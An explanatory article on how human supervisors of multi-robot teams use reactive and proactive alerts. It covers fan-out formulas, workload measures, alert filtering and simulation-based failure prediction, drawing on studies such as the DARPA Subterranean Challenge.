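# Proactive and reactive alerts for human supervisors of robot teams

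## What does the supervisor of a robot team do?

The supervisor of a robot team is a person who oversees several largely autonomous robots and steps in when one needs help. The robots may be drones, walking or wheeled machines, or automated vehicles, and the supervisor usually sits at a screen some distance away. The supervisor sets goals, follows progress and corrects mistakes, while software on each robot steers and avoids obstacles. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Since nobody can watch every robot at once, most such systems give alerts, which are signals that direct the supervisor's attention to a condition such as a robot that has stopped moving. Alerts can be reactive, reporting something that has already happened, or proactive, warning of something the system predicts.

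In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) divide supervisory control into two loops. In the first, the robot interacts with the world by sensing its surroundings, acting and sensing again. In the second, it interacts with the person, who receives status reports and sends instructions through the interface. With a single robot, both loops can run all the time. With several, the person can complete the second loop for only one robot at a time and has to neglect the rest, which causes most of the job's difficulty.

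### An hour underground

One person might supervise four robots that are searching a collapsed mine for survivors. Radio reaches only part of the tunnels, so the robots drop in and out of contact. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set teams a similar task in September 2021, at the final of its three-year Subterranean Challenge. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins standing in for survivors, and only one team member, the "Human Supervisor", could manage the robots during the run.

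The supervisor spends a good part of the time monitoring positions, battery levels, camera images and a growing map. When radio contact is patchy, some of this information is always out of date. The icon of a robot beyond radio range shows only where it last made contact. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describe robots that travel back towards the base to hand over their data, so the supervisor may learn of a discovery or a fault well after it happens.

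The supervisor also assigns work, sometimes by sending one robot to a specific place. But Robinson and colleagues found that their operators spent about 70% of mission time in a mode where the robots divide the exploration among themselves and the person guides them by marking parts of the map as urgent. Meanwhile, the robots' detection software keeps proposing objects that might be survivors. The supervisor compares each image with its place on the map and decides whether to report it. In the final, teams could submit only 45 reports for the 40 objects, so they had little room for mistakes.

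When a robot stops, the supervisor has to work out why. It may be stuck against a rock, low on battery, or working normally but out of contact, and each problem calls for a different response. The supervisor may set a new waypoint, reroute the robot, or drive it directly for a while. Another competitor's account, *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), describes how the team added a joystick and manually placed goals after field trials revealed situations in which quick human intervention helped. However, Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

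Supervisors also have duties unrelated to the robots, such as updating a rescue commander or telling a medic which entrance is clear. These duties matter for alerts because they affect where the supervisor is looking when something goes wrong. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) points to research in which operators neglected to monitor their robots during busy periods that the robots had not caused.

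Robinson and colleagues tested whether a human operator helps robots that can already explore by themselves. They ran 16 real search missions, about ten hours in total, some with an operator and some without. The teams with an operator found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events, although scores were comparable in routine conditions. They were also slower to respond to information from the robots. These results are roughly what one would expect if the operator contributes judgement about where to look and what to avoid, but has limited attention.

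### How many robots can one person handle?

Researchers have tried to put a number on the scarcity. They start from two times.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without human attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich represent it with a curve of the robot's effectiveness, which falls the longer the robot goes without attention. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below a minimum the designer has chosen. It depends on the terrain as well as the robot, so the same robot can go longer without attention in an open hall than among rubble.

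Interaction time is how long the supervisor must attend to a robot before they can leave it alone again. Little of this time is spent typing or steering. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) splits it into four parts: looking over the robots to choose which one needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. A smarter robot can take over some of the problem solving. Choosing a robot and recalling what it was doing tend to take longer as the team grows.

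Fan-out is the estimated number of robots that one supervisor can handle. In its basic form,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot in the mine can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it. Fan-out is 60 / 20 + 1 = 4. The supervisor attends to robot 1 from 0 to 20 seconds, robot 2 from 20 to 40, robot 3 from 40 to 60 and robot 4 from 60 to 80. By then robot 1 has been alone for 60 seconds and needs attention again. The "+ 1" counts the robot that is receiving attention while the other three work alone.

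The figure is also optimistic. On this timetable, a supervisor with four such robots is busy every second of the shift and has no time for the rescue commander. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of an 80-second cycle is 56 seconds, enough for fewer than three robots at 20 seconds each.

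Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. They had found neglect time hard to measure, because people step in early when they see a robot heading for a dead end or when they don't trust it. So they divided activity time, the period for which a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. If a robot keeps working while its supervisor attends to it, activity time equals neglect time plus interaction time, and the two formulas agree. If it stands still during the interaction, the "+ 1" disappears.

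In one of their contests, eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots available. Fan-out was about 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 with robots that bounced off obstacles and carried on, and 5.1 with robots that planned a path around the obstacles they could see. Reducing the number of obstacles raised the last figure to 9.1, with the same robots and interface. Fan-out therefore depends partly on the task, and a reported figure is incomplete without a description of it.

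### The cost of waiting

The basic formula assumes that help arrives the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell dropped that assumption. In their version a robot that has fallen below the acceptable level may have to wait, for either of two reasons: the supervisor is busy with another robot, or the supervisor has not noticed the problem. They add both to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

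With 20 seconds of waiting, the formula gives 60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5 robots for the mine. The supervisor who could handle four robots without waiting can now handle two, or three if some of them perform badly some of the time. A robot also waits while the supervisor thinks about its problem and acts on it, but Cummings and Mitchell already include that delay in interaction time. Later summaries, such as the one in *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), list action alongside the other sources of waiting, and a reader who then adds it to the denominator will count it twice.

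Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen. Each person had one of four levels of computer support, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. In the busier sessions, estimated capacity was 36% to 67% lower when the waits were included, depending on the support. The 36% reduction was for the most automated system, which should have had the least waiting.

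Waiting because nobody had noticed that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones (these shares include the delay inside interaction time). Participants left drones circling for no reason, or let them fly into a threat area without responding.

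These percentages describe a drop in a calculated ceiling; every participant in the experiment supervised exactly four drones. There were 12 participants, three for each level of support, and Cummings and Mitchell say that this small number limits how far the results generalise. The exact figures will not carry over to another system. The finding that unnoticed problems lowered the ceiling more than queues did is more likely to carry over, because a supervisor cannot prioritise a problem they have not noticed.

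The formula has a mixed record. Crandall and Cummings gave 12 people teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots and asked them to fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, while teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller teams did. The best size therefore lay between four and six. The basic formula gave a different estimate depending on which team size the measurements came from, because neglect time changed with team size. People left their robots alone for longer when they had eight than when they had two. Including waiting time made the estimates more consistent, but too low. Cummings and Mitchell had offered their formula as an upper limit, but people managed more robots than it predicted.

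One likely reason is that the formula includes waiting time in its denominator. While one robot waits, the supervisor is already working on another, so counting the wait as supervisor time too counts some of the same minutes twice. The formula is still useful for comparing designs, because it shows which delays matter and what shortening them might gain, but it is a poor basis for a staffing plan. Other experiments do not supply a standard number either. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024), a review of 35 experiments with one person and several robots, reports two studies that put fan-out at nine robots, alongside the plateau at six that Crandall and Cummings found.

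### Situation awareness and workload

Noticing a problem is part of what researchers call situation awareness, which has three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as seeing that robot 3 has not moved. The second is understanding what it means, such as knowing that robot 3 is stuck in mud and that robot 4, deeper in the mine, depends on it to relay its radio signal. The third is anticipating what comes next, which here is that robot 4 will soon lose contact unless it turns back. A supervisor can have the first level without the others, and an alert that reads "robot 3 has stopped" supplies only the first.

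Crandall and Cummings distinguish awareness of one robot's situation from awareness of the whole team. A supervisor who pays close attention to one robot becomes more aware of its situation but less aware of the team. In their maze experiment, participants became worse at picking the robot that most needed service as the team grew.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Of the 22 studies in Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski's review that measured workload, 18 used it. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight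 is the number of times it was chosen divided by 15, and the weighted ratings add up to a score between 0 and 100. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the unweighted average of the six ratings.

The questionnaire takes little effort to administer and makes studies easy to compare. But one score for a whole session gives little information about the half-minute when two robots failed together, and Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski note that such questionnaires seem rather insensitive to changes in the task.

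Lower workload often improves a supervisor's situation awareness, since a busy person has less attention to spare. But Cummings and Mitchell point out that awareness can also fall when the supervisor has too little to do and becomes bored or complacent, so reducing workload does not guarantee that the supervisor will notice the next problem.

### The job of an alert

Without alerts, a supervisor has to check robots 1 to 4 in turn, then start again. Each check takes time, most find nothing wrong, and a problem that starts just after a check goes unnoticed until the next round. With alerts, the supervisor can respond when a robot needs attention instead of scanning continuously. In the mine, if all 20 seconds of waiting came from unnoticed problems and alerts cut the wait to 5 seconds, fan-out would rise from 2.5 to 60 / (20 + 5) + 1 = 3.4.

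Teams in the Subterranean Challenge improvised this help. Team Explorer gave its single operator human aides to remind the operator of certain tasks, according to *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024). Team CoSTAR built a software assistant for much the same purpose, and *NeBula* (2021) says it supported the lone supervisor during setup and the mission.

The drawback is that the supervisor comes to depend on the alerts. Each one interrupts other work, even when it isn't worth the interruption. Robinson and colleagues' robots had to tolerate many false detections to catch the real objects. Passing them all on would have overwhelmed the operator, so the robots filtered them on board first. Even a sensible prompt can draw attention to the wrong place. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's drone display highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes.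 Its users became so absorbed in adjusting the future schedule that they lost track of drones that needed help now. Only three people used that version, so this is only a hint that earlier information is not always better.

The supervisor also draws conclusions from the absence of an alert. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, a warning appeared beside a robot's button when, for example, the robot had reached its goal and needed a new task. No warning meant that the robot was making satisfactory progress, as far as the system could detect. A supervisor who accepts this stops checking robots without warnings, as the alerts are meant to allow, and so will be slow to find any fault the system misses. Patchy radio contact makes this worse, because a robot that is out of range shows no alert whether it is working perfectly or lying on its side.

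## What makes an alert proactive or reactive?

Whether an alert is reactive or proactive depends on when it comes, relative to the event it concerns. Most failures develop in stages, and an alert can come at any of them. Here is one from the mine, with invented times:

| | Cause | Precursor | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 10:00 | 10:02 | 10:05 | 10:09 |
| **What happens** | Robot 3's left track starts slipping on wet clay | Robot 3 drifts half a metre off its path | Robot 3 stops, stuck in mud | Robot 4 drives on without its radio relay and loses contact |

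A precursor is an observable condition that makes a later failure more likely but not certain. Robot 3, for example, might have reached firmer ground and steered back.

A reactive alert is one that the system sends after the event it reports has occurred. A proactive alert is one that the system sends before a predicted event, while someone can still prevent it. In terms of time:

reactive: event ≤ alert

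proactive: alert ≤ last chance to prevent the event < event

Suppose robot 3 will enter mud at 10:05 unless a new order reaches it by 10:04. A warning at 10:02 is proactive, with a lead time of three minutes. An alert at 10:05 or later is reactive. A warning at 10:04:30 is neither, because it still predicts the event but comes too late to prevent it. A warning about a robot that would have stayed out of the mud anyway is still proactive, but it is also a false alarm.

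In *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues (2019) call earlier alert systems for disaster response "purely reactive" because they notify the supervisor only after something undesirable has happened. In *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022) instead distinguish systems by the evidence they use. Their reactive detectors assess the robot's current sensor readings, while their proactive detector combines those readings with the robot's planned path to estimate the probability of a future failure. The two distinctions usually classify a system the same way, but timing matters more to supervisors, who need to know whether they can still prevent harm.

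### The same alert can be both

Whether an alert is proactive or reactive depends on the event in question, so calling a system "proactive" means little without naming the event. "Robot 3 is off its path" is reactive about the deviation, which has already happened, and proactive about the stop that may follow. The short-term conflict alert, well known in air traffic control, is similar. According to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), it goes off when two aircraft breach their minimum spacing, while controllers still have a short time to prevent a collision. It is reactive about the spacing and proactive about the collision.

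In a team, a problem with one robot can affect a later event involving another. In one simulated mission, Al-Hussaini and colleagues found that losing one robot lowered another's chance of making a planned meeting by 0 to 41%, depending on when and where the first robot failed. An alert about the loss is reactive for the first robot, but it could also warn the supervisor about the meeting. If the alert reports only the loss, the supervisor has to work out the connection under pressure.

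Whether an alert is proactive or reactive also depends on who receives it. The robot that Ji and colleagues used drives between rows of corn at about 0.6 metres per second, and their detector covers the next 1.8 metres, or about three seconds of driving. That may be enough time for the robot to stop itself. A supervisor who is busy with another robot would hardly have time to find the right window on the screen, so they couldn't prevent the problem that the alert predicts.

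### Some hard cases

A low-battery notice warns that a robot may run out of power in a tunnel. It looks reactive because the charge has already dropped below a set level, but it is proactive about the loss of power if the robot has enough charge left to get back. If not, the notice comes too late to save the robot, though the supervisor may still be able to save its data by sending the robot somewhere within radio range.

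A stuck robot's request for help is reactive about getting stuck. Ji and colleagues define a failure as any state in which the robot cannot continue its task without a person, so a request made from such a state always comes after the failure. The request can still be proactive about the consequences. If robot 3 asks for help at 10:05, the supervisor has up to four minutes to halt robot 4. If a robot has learned to ask for help when it is unsure but not yet stuck, its request could be proactive about getting stuck as well.

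A warning that a human order will probably fail is proactive because nothing has gone wrong in the field yet. The precursor is the order itself, so the warning can come much earlier than one that depends on the robot's sensors. Al-Hussaini and colleagues describe a robot ordered to explore and to rescue any disabled robot nearby. The supervisor has left out the phrase "which has not been helped yet". If a rescue attempt fails, the robot goes back to exploring, finds the same disabled robot and tries again, perhaps until it is disabled too. Their system looks for such problems by simulating the mission, so the supervisor can correct the order before the robot sets off. It can also warn of missed meetings, rescues that will never take place, routes through risky areas, overcrowded search areas and excessively long journeys.

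Some alerts warn of failures that nobody can prevent. Suppose a robot has eight minutes to reach a meeting point 600 metres away and its top speed is one metre per second. Even in a straight line, it needs ten minutes. Al-Hussaini and colleagues include this check in their system, which can establish that the robot will be late without estimating any probabilities. The alert isn't proactive about the late arrival, because no order can get the robot there in time, but it may be proactive about a later event, such as the other robot wasting half an hour at the meeting point. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses "proactive" more loosely, for predictions that allow someone to avoid a failure or reduce the damage from it. The stricter definition also includes predictions that only help reduce damage, if the damage counts as a separate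 event.

However, a failure that is certain may still be preventable. The same system can also prove that no robot will rescue a disabled teammate under the team's current instructions. This failure is certain only while those instructions stay the same, and the supervisor can change them.

When radio contact is patchy, a robot may already have failed by the time the system predicts that it will. In *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, a shorter account of their system, Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta describe simulating forward from each robot's last known state, which produces estimates of past as well as future events. If robot 3 got stuck ten minutes ago beyond radio range, a message that it is likely to get stuck comes after the event but is as uncertain as a forecast. The supervisor would do better to treat the message as an estimate of the robot's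 current state and send another robot to check.

### Eight types of alert

Alerts can also be sorted by what prompts them. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes monitoring software built for small army units, with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and for teams of a few robots that search for and pursue intruders. In both cases, the software compares incoming reports with a plan that the whole team shares. The paper lists eight types of alert, generalised from the two systems. The examples in this table come from the paper, and the last column applies the definitions above.

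| Type | Example | What the supervisor may still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan constraint violated | A team member is late or out of position | A failed joint action |
| Policy constraint violated | A robot's battery is running low, which threatens a standing rule against losing robots | The loss of the robot |
| New opportunity detected | An unexpected target appears, so a better plan may exist | A missed chance |
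| Adversarial activity detected | Hostile vehicles appear on a route the plan marks for monitoring | An attack on the team |
| Violation, opportunity or adversarial activity projected | A robot due somewhere by a set time is falling further and further behind | The late arrival itself |
| Contingency plan suggested | Hostile forces reach a place for which the plan holds a prepared response | The harm from continuing with the old plan |
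| System problem detected | No data is arriving from the sensors | Decisions based on old information |
| Reporting requirement triggered | A robot sees a fire and has orders to report fires | The spread of the fire |

Only the projected type is always about the future. The other seven report something that has already happened, although most matter because of what may happen next.

Only one of the nine alerts in the software's version for robots was a forecast, and it warned of a collision expected within the next few seconds. The others included alerts for a robot that was stuck, moving away from its next waypoint or no longer reporting. Wilkins and colleagues left most forecasting of failures to future work because it takes a lot of computation, and their robots had only 20% of their processors available for control and monitoring combined.

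### Is the alert worth the interruption?

An alert can be accurate and still not be worth sending. Wilkins and colleagues define the value of information as how much it would help the supervisor make a decision. They distinguish this from the value of an alert, which is how much it would help to draw the supervisor's attention to that information now, after allowing for the disruption.

The value of a piece of information and the value of an alert about it usually rise and fall together, but not always. News that robot 2 has found a shortcut may be valuable, yet an alert about it has little value while the supervisor is trying to save robot 3. Information the supervisor received an hour ago has almost no value as news, but a reminder may be very valuable if the information affects an upcoming decision and the supervisor seems to have forgotten it.

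Wilkins and colleagues' software uses rules drawn from experts, rather than exact calculations of either value, to decide whether to send an alert and at which priority, with four levels for the army and three for the robots. They argue that nobody can list every option and its payoff in such settings, and that precise figures from a poor model give a false sense of security. The software can't directly measure what the supervisor has noticed, so it keeps a history of past alerts and assumes that the supervisor is aware of anything recent.

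Most of the filtering follows from that assumption. After an alert about a friendly unit, the army version suppresses alerts of the same type about that unit for 120 seconds. The interval is 90 seconds for hostile forces. An alert expires after 12 minutes and no longer suppresses new ones, since the supervisor may have forgotten it. The software also ignores small deviations. By default, a unit has to be 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late to trigger an alert, and a plan can set tighter limits for closely coordinated actions. As a deviation grows, the software repeats the alert only at set steps and usually at a lower priority. It also merges related alerts about several subordinates into one about the unit they belong to.

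The robot version has to allow for harmless behaviour that looks like a fault. A robot may briefly make no progress towards its waypoint while turning, or pause while its satellite positioning recovers, so the software waits before sending an alert. When a robot loses sight of an intruder, its controller gets the signal immediately, but the human gets an alert only if the robot doesn't find the intruder again within a set time.

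In a simulated army operation, the software received more than 45,000 events in 90 minutes. The battalion commander's copy of the software sent 73 alerts, or one every 74 seconds. Wilkins and colleagues and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts should not have been sent, and that none of those had the highest priority. This is encouraging, but the developers were partly judging their own work, and they report no comparable figure for the robot teams. They also had no data on how many unwanted alerts it takes to impair a commander's performance.

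An unwanted alert can still be correct. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* distinguishes false alarms that have no justification from nuisance alarms, which are correct according to the system's settings. For example, an alert that a robot is 31 seconds late can be accurate even if the supervisor doesn't care about the delay.

### How the two kinds compare

| | Reactive alert | Proactive alert |
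|---|---|---|
| **Evidence available** | Readings of the event itself, such as tracks turning while the robot stays put | Precursors, the robot's plan, and a model of how such situations develop |
| **Certainty** | Usually high, within the limits of the sensors | A probability, usually lower the further ahead the event is |
| **Options left to the supervisor** | Repair, rescue, and limiting the consequences | Prevention as well, such as rerouting, recalling the robot or changing an order |
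| **Typical error** | Coming too late to prevent the damage | A false alarm about something that would not have happened |
| **What the supervisor can verify** | The event, for example on the robot's camera | The precursor and the plan, but not the event |

The typical error of a proactive alert depends on its threshold, how likely a failure must be before the system warns of it. In *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, Kuchar (1997) plots unnecessary alerts against collisions using probabilistic models of the sensors, the vehicle and the human response. A designer can then choose a point on the curve. A lower threshold generally prevents more collisions but produces more unnecessary alerts, and only better sensors or better predictions can reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts.

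Proactive alerts are harder to verify than reactive ones, and this is difficult to fix. A camera image or a position reading will usually show whether robot 3 has stopped. To check a warning that it is going to stop, the supervisor can confirm that it is off its path and see the mud ahead, but they still have to judge whether it will get through.

### When the supervisor prevents the failure

That judgement is no easier in hindsight, because if the supervisor acts on a correct warning and prevents the failure, the warning looks just like a false alarm.

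Suppose the system warns ten times in a shift that a robot is about to get stuck, each time about a different robot. The supervisor reroutes eight of the robots and lets two carry on, and one of those two gets stuck. A log that counts a warning as correct only if a failure follows will show one correct warning and nine false alarms. But the eight rerouted robots had no chance to get stuck where the system predicted, so the true number of correct warnings could be anything from one to nine. We can't determine that number from the two robots that carried on, because the supervisor probably left alone the ones that looked safe.

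People may also act before the alert arrives. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft. They found that 47% of the alerts were false and that controllers often responded before the alert. Early action makes any false-alarm rate harder to interpret, because the controller may be the reason no conflict occurred.

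One way round the problem is to test a warning system on recordings, where no warning can change the outcome and each one can be compared with what actually happened. Ji and colleagues played back 1.3 kilometres of drives in which people had needed to reset the robot 11 times after something went wrong. Their detector caught 10 of the 11 failures and produced nine false detections. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, and a recording can't show whether a supervisor would have used the warnings well. The detector often went wrong when the robot had a close call but recovered by itself. Counting these warnings as false seems harsh, since the danger was real.

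Simulation allows a more direct comparison, because a researcher can run the same situation with and without the supervisor's action and see whether the failure occurs without it. The result is only as reliable as the simulation's model of the terrain. Even with an accurate model, a single run without a failure doesn't refute a warning of a 70% chance of failure, because three in ten such warnings should be followed by no failure. Researchers have to judge probabilistic warnings over many cases, but a supervisor sees only a few, most of them altered by their own actions.

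### What reactive alerts do better

Reactive alerts mostly avoid this problem, because the event has already happened and the supervisor can inspect it. They also make it easier to decide on a risky response. Few supervisors would send a second robot into a dangerous tunnel because the first might get stuck, but they might send one if the first is already stuck.

Reactive alerts can also catch failures nobody foresaw. An alert for a robot that hasn't moved for a minute works whether the cause is mud, a broken axle or a software crash. Wilkins and colleagues used an alert for any robot that stopped reporting, by default after five seconds. It revealed hardware, software and network problems that people took considerably longer to notice without it, though it couldn't identify the cause.

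A prediction usually requires more prior knowledge. Al-Hussaini and colleagues need estimates of how likely robots are to fail and a list of conditions to watch for, and they acknowledge that their list is incomplete. Some failures also have no usable precursor. If part of the roof falls on robot 3, the first sign may be that robot 3 has stopped.

A robot team needs both kinds of alert. Proactive alerts give the supervisor a chance to prevent a failure, such as a robot getting stuck in mud. Reactive alerts cover cases where the prediction was wrong, the supervisor was busy or nobody had thought of the problem. Records of past failures can also improve the predictions. Ji and colleagues trained their detector on 29,292 moments of driving, 2,258 of which led to a failure. They could label those moments because the robot's log showed when a person had taken over.

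## How can a system foresee trouble in a robot team?

A system can foresee trouble by simulating the rest of the mission many times and counting how often it goes wrong. Al-Hussaini and colleagues built their alert system on this idea and designed it for a disaster area of several square kilometres with a few widely spaced radio beacons. A robot can exchange messages with the base only when it is near a beacon, so it works alone for long periods on detailed orders, and the supervisor has to anticipate what those orders will lead to. Other methods estimate whether a single robot can manage its task, or whether the supervisor will step in before a problem does any damage.

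### From orders to simulated missions

In Al-Hussaini and colleagues' system, a supervisor can give a robot seven kinds of task: explore, navigate, rescue, rendezvous (meet another robot at a set place and time), relay (find another robot and replace its orders), return and wait. Orders can include conditions, such as "explore the east gallery until 10:15, then meet robot 2, but help any disabled robot you find on the way".

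The first step is to rewrite these orders as "if" and "while" statements and turn them into a state machine, which is a diagram of the states a robot can be in and the conditions for moving between them. One task may need several states. A rendezvous, for example, consists of travelling to the meeting place, waiting there and exchanging information. Al-Hussaini and colleagues left automatic translation from English to future work, so mistakes can occur at this step.

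Each state machine then starts from its robot's latest report. Robots that return to a beacon also report on teammates they have met. The reports differ in age, so if robot 1 last reported at 10:10, robot 2 at 10:02 and robot 3 at 9:50, the simulation starts at 9:50 and fills in what each robot may have done since its last report.

The computer then moves all the state machines forward together in short time steps. It uses estimates of how often robots break down, how long tasks take and how rescues turn out to pick these events at random. A rescue may succeed, fail, or disable the rescuer too. Because the robots affect one another, one breakdown can change what several others do. A run ends when every robot has either returned or stopped working. The simulation leaves out fine detail so that the computer can quickly do many runs, each showing one way the mission might go.

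### A missed meeting as a formula

The supervisor chooses which situations to be warned about. The system expresses each one in metric temporal logic, a notation for stating what is true and when. The notation combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as ◊ ("at some time") and □ ("at all times"), each of which can have a time window.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 should meet at junction X between 10:20 and 10:30, and the supervisor wants a warning if there is at least a 30% chance that they will miss each other. The condition is

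P≥0.3 [ □(10:20, 10:30) ¬(L1 = X ∧ L2 = X) ]

L1 and L2 are the robots' locations, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, the probability is at least 0.3 that at every moment between 10:20 and 10:30, the two robots are not both at X. The computer checks the part in square brackets against each run:

| Run | What happens | Do the robots miss each other? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 1 arrives at 10:21 and robot 2 at 10:24 | No |
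| 2 | Robot 1 stops to help robot 4 and arrives at 10:34 | Yes |
| 3 | Robot 2 breaks down at 10:12 | Yes |

If the answer is "yes" in 380 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability is 0.38. That is above the threshold, so the system issues an alert.

Al-Hussaini and colleagues print this formula with ◊ in place of □, although they describe the condition as the robots "never being together". With ◊, the condition is true if the robots are apart at any moment in the window, so almost every successful meeting would count as missed, including run 1, where robot 1 had not arrived at 10:20.

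A condition can also specify a duration. The alert for overcrowded search areas goes off only when too many robots have been exploring a region for longer than a set time, so two robots whose paths briefly cross there don't trigger it.

In their shorter account of the system, Al-Hussaini and colleagues explain why one robot's breakdown can make another miss a meeting. Under the orders they tested, rescue took priority over the meeting. A robot on its way to the meeting would stop to help a disabled teammate it found, and might then run out of time. If it found the teammate long before the meeting, it could help and still arrive on time. The effect on a planned meeting therefore varies greatly with when and where the breakdown happens.

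### Simulating rare events

Counting the runs in which an event occurs works poorly when the event is rare. Al-Hussaini and colleagues give the example of the incomplete rescue order, which can send a robot back repeatedly to a teammate it can't revive. This happens only if another robot breaks down nearby and the first rescue fails. The researchers used 20,000 ordinary runs to estimate the probability of this loop at 0.00015, which corresponds to three of those runs. At that rate, 500 ordinary runs would have only a 7% chance of containing the loop.

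Their solution, which they call "smart simulation", is to trigger the critical event on purpose. The computer makes a robot break down nearby in every run, counts how often the loop follows, and then corrects for the fact that such breakdowns are rare:

P(loop) = P(critical event) × P(loop, given the critical event)

Suppose the critical event occurs in one mission out of 1,000, and 65 of 500 targeted runs end in the loop. The estimated probability of the loop is then 0.001 × 65/500 = 0.00013. These inputs are invented, but the answer matches what Al-Hussaini and colleagues obtained from 500 targeted runs. The formula assumes that the loop can't happen without the critical event. If several different events could lead to the loop, the computer must repeat the calculation for each one and add the results, without counting any mission twice.

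The estimate of 0.00015 rests on three runs out of 20,000, which is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.00003 to 0.00044. Its closeness to the other estimate, 0.00013, therefore shows that smart simulation gives an answer of roughly the right size, but not that the answer is accurate to within a few per cent.

Al-Hussaini and colleagues also say that smart simulation reduces the number of runs by a factor of at least 100, but their own figures don't support this. They estimate that ordinary simulation needs at least 14,000 runs to detect the loop confidently, which is 28 times smart simulation's 500. Even the full 20,000 runs would be only 40 times as many.

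However, the saving could be much larger for someone who wants to measure the probability rather than just discover that the loop is possible. With the invented inputs above, ordinary simulation would need more than half a million runs to match the precision of 500 targeted ones. That comparison assumes the designer already knows exactly how likely the critical event is.

### When the simulation is wrong or out of date

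The designer has to estimate that probability. If robots break down three times as often as the model assumes, the estimate for the loop will be about three times too low. More runs won't correct this, because they reduce only the random error in the count. Al-Hussaini and colleagues acknowledge that the chance elements of a mission are hard to model well, and that the estimates may match reality poorly as the mission becomes larger and more uncertain.

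Some errors are harder to spot because they don't show up in the results. If the model doesn't include clay becoming slippery after rain, no run will show a robot stuck for that reason, and the supervisor will see a low probability of failure. Smart simulation has the same weakness. It identifies critical events from the conditions in the robots' state machines, so it can't trigger an event that nobody put in the model.

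Old reports also make a forecast less specific to each robot. If robot 2 last made contact an hour ago, its simulated positions will be spread over much of the mine, and the forecast will mostly reflect what robots with its orders usually do. That is reasonable if the model is sound, but if a tunnel has collapsed since the last report, every run will still send robots through it. The supervisor therefore needs to know the age of the data as well as the probability. A 38% chance of a missed meeting is more informative if both robots reported two minutes ago.

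Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested these predictions in their own simulator, without human supervisors; a user study came later. The method could find complicated problems in a simulated mission, but the tests couldn't show how often its predictions would be right in a real disaster area, where robots may fail in ways the model doesn't include.

### Proving that a robot will not do something

An event that occurs in none of the simulated runs may be impossible or just rare. Zero occurrences in 500 ordinary runs are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.6%. In some cases, the system can also prove that a robot will not reach a certain state.

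The system uses a reachability test. It takes the robot's state machine and removes the conditions, which leaves a network of states joined by arrows. It then follows every arrow from the robot's last known state and lists all the states the robot could reach. If a state isn't on the list, the robot can't reach it under its current orders.

Removing the conditions makes the test cautious, because the computer treats every branch as open, including branches the robot would never take in practice. The list may therefore include states the robot will never reach, but it won't leave out any that it could. The robot won't attempt a rescue that is missing from the list, though it might not attempt every rescue that is listed.

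In Al-Hussaini and colleagues' example, a robot has orders to explore areas 1 and 2 in turn and rescue any disabled robot it finds there. If a certain event happens, it must move on to areas 3 and 4. The supervisor learns that a teammate is disabled in area 2, and the first robot last reported from area 3. Nothing in its orders would send it back from area 3 to make a rescue in area 2, so the test shows immediately that it won't help. A supervisor who remembered only "rescue any disabled robot" might have assumed that help was on the way.

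The proof must also account for the other robots, because one of them could relay new orders to the robot in area 3. A disabled robot might have relay orders that it would carry out if someone revived it. For a working robot, the proof requires that no working teammate will bring it new orders or try to rescue any disabled robot. The computer checks this by running the same kind of search on each teammate's state machine.

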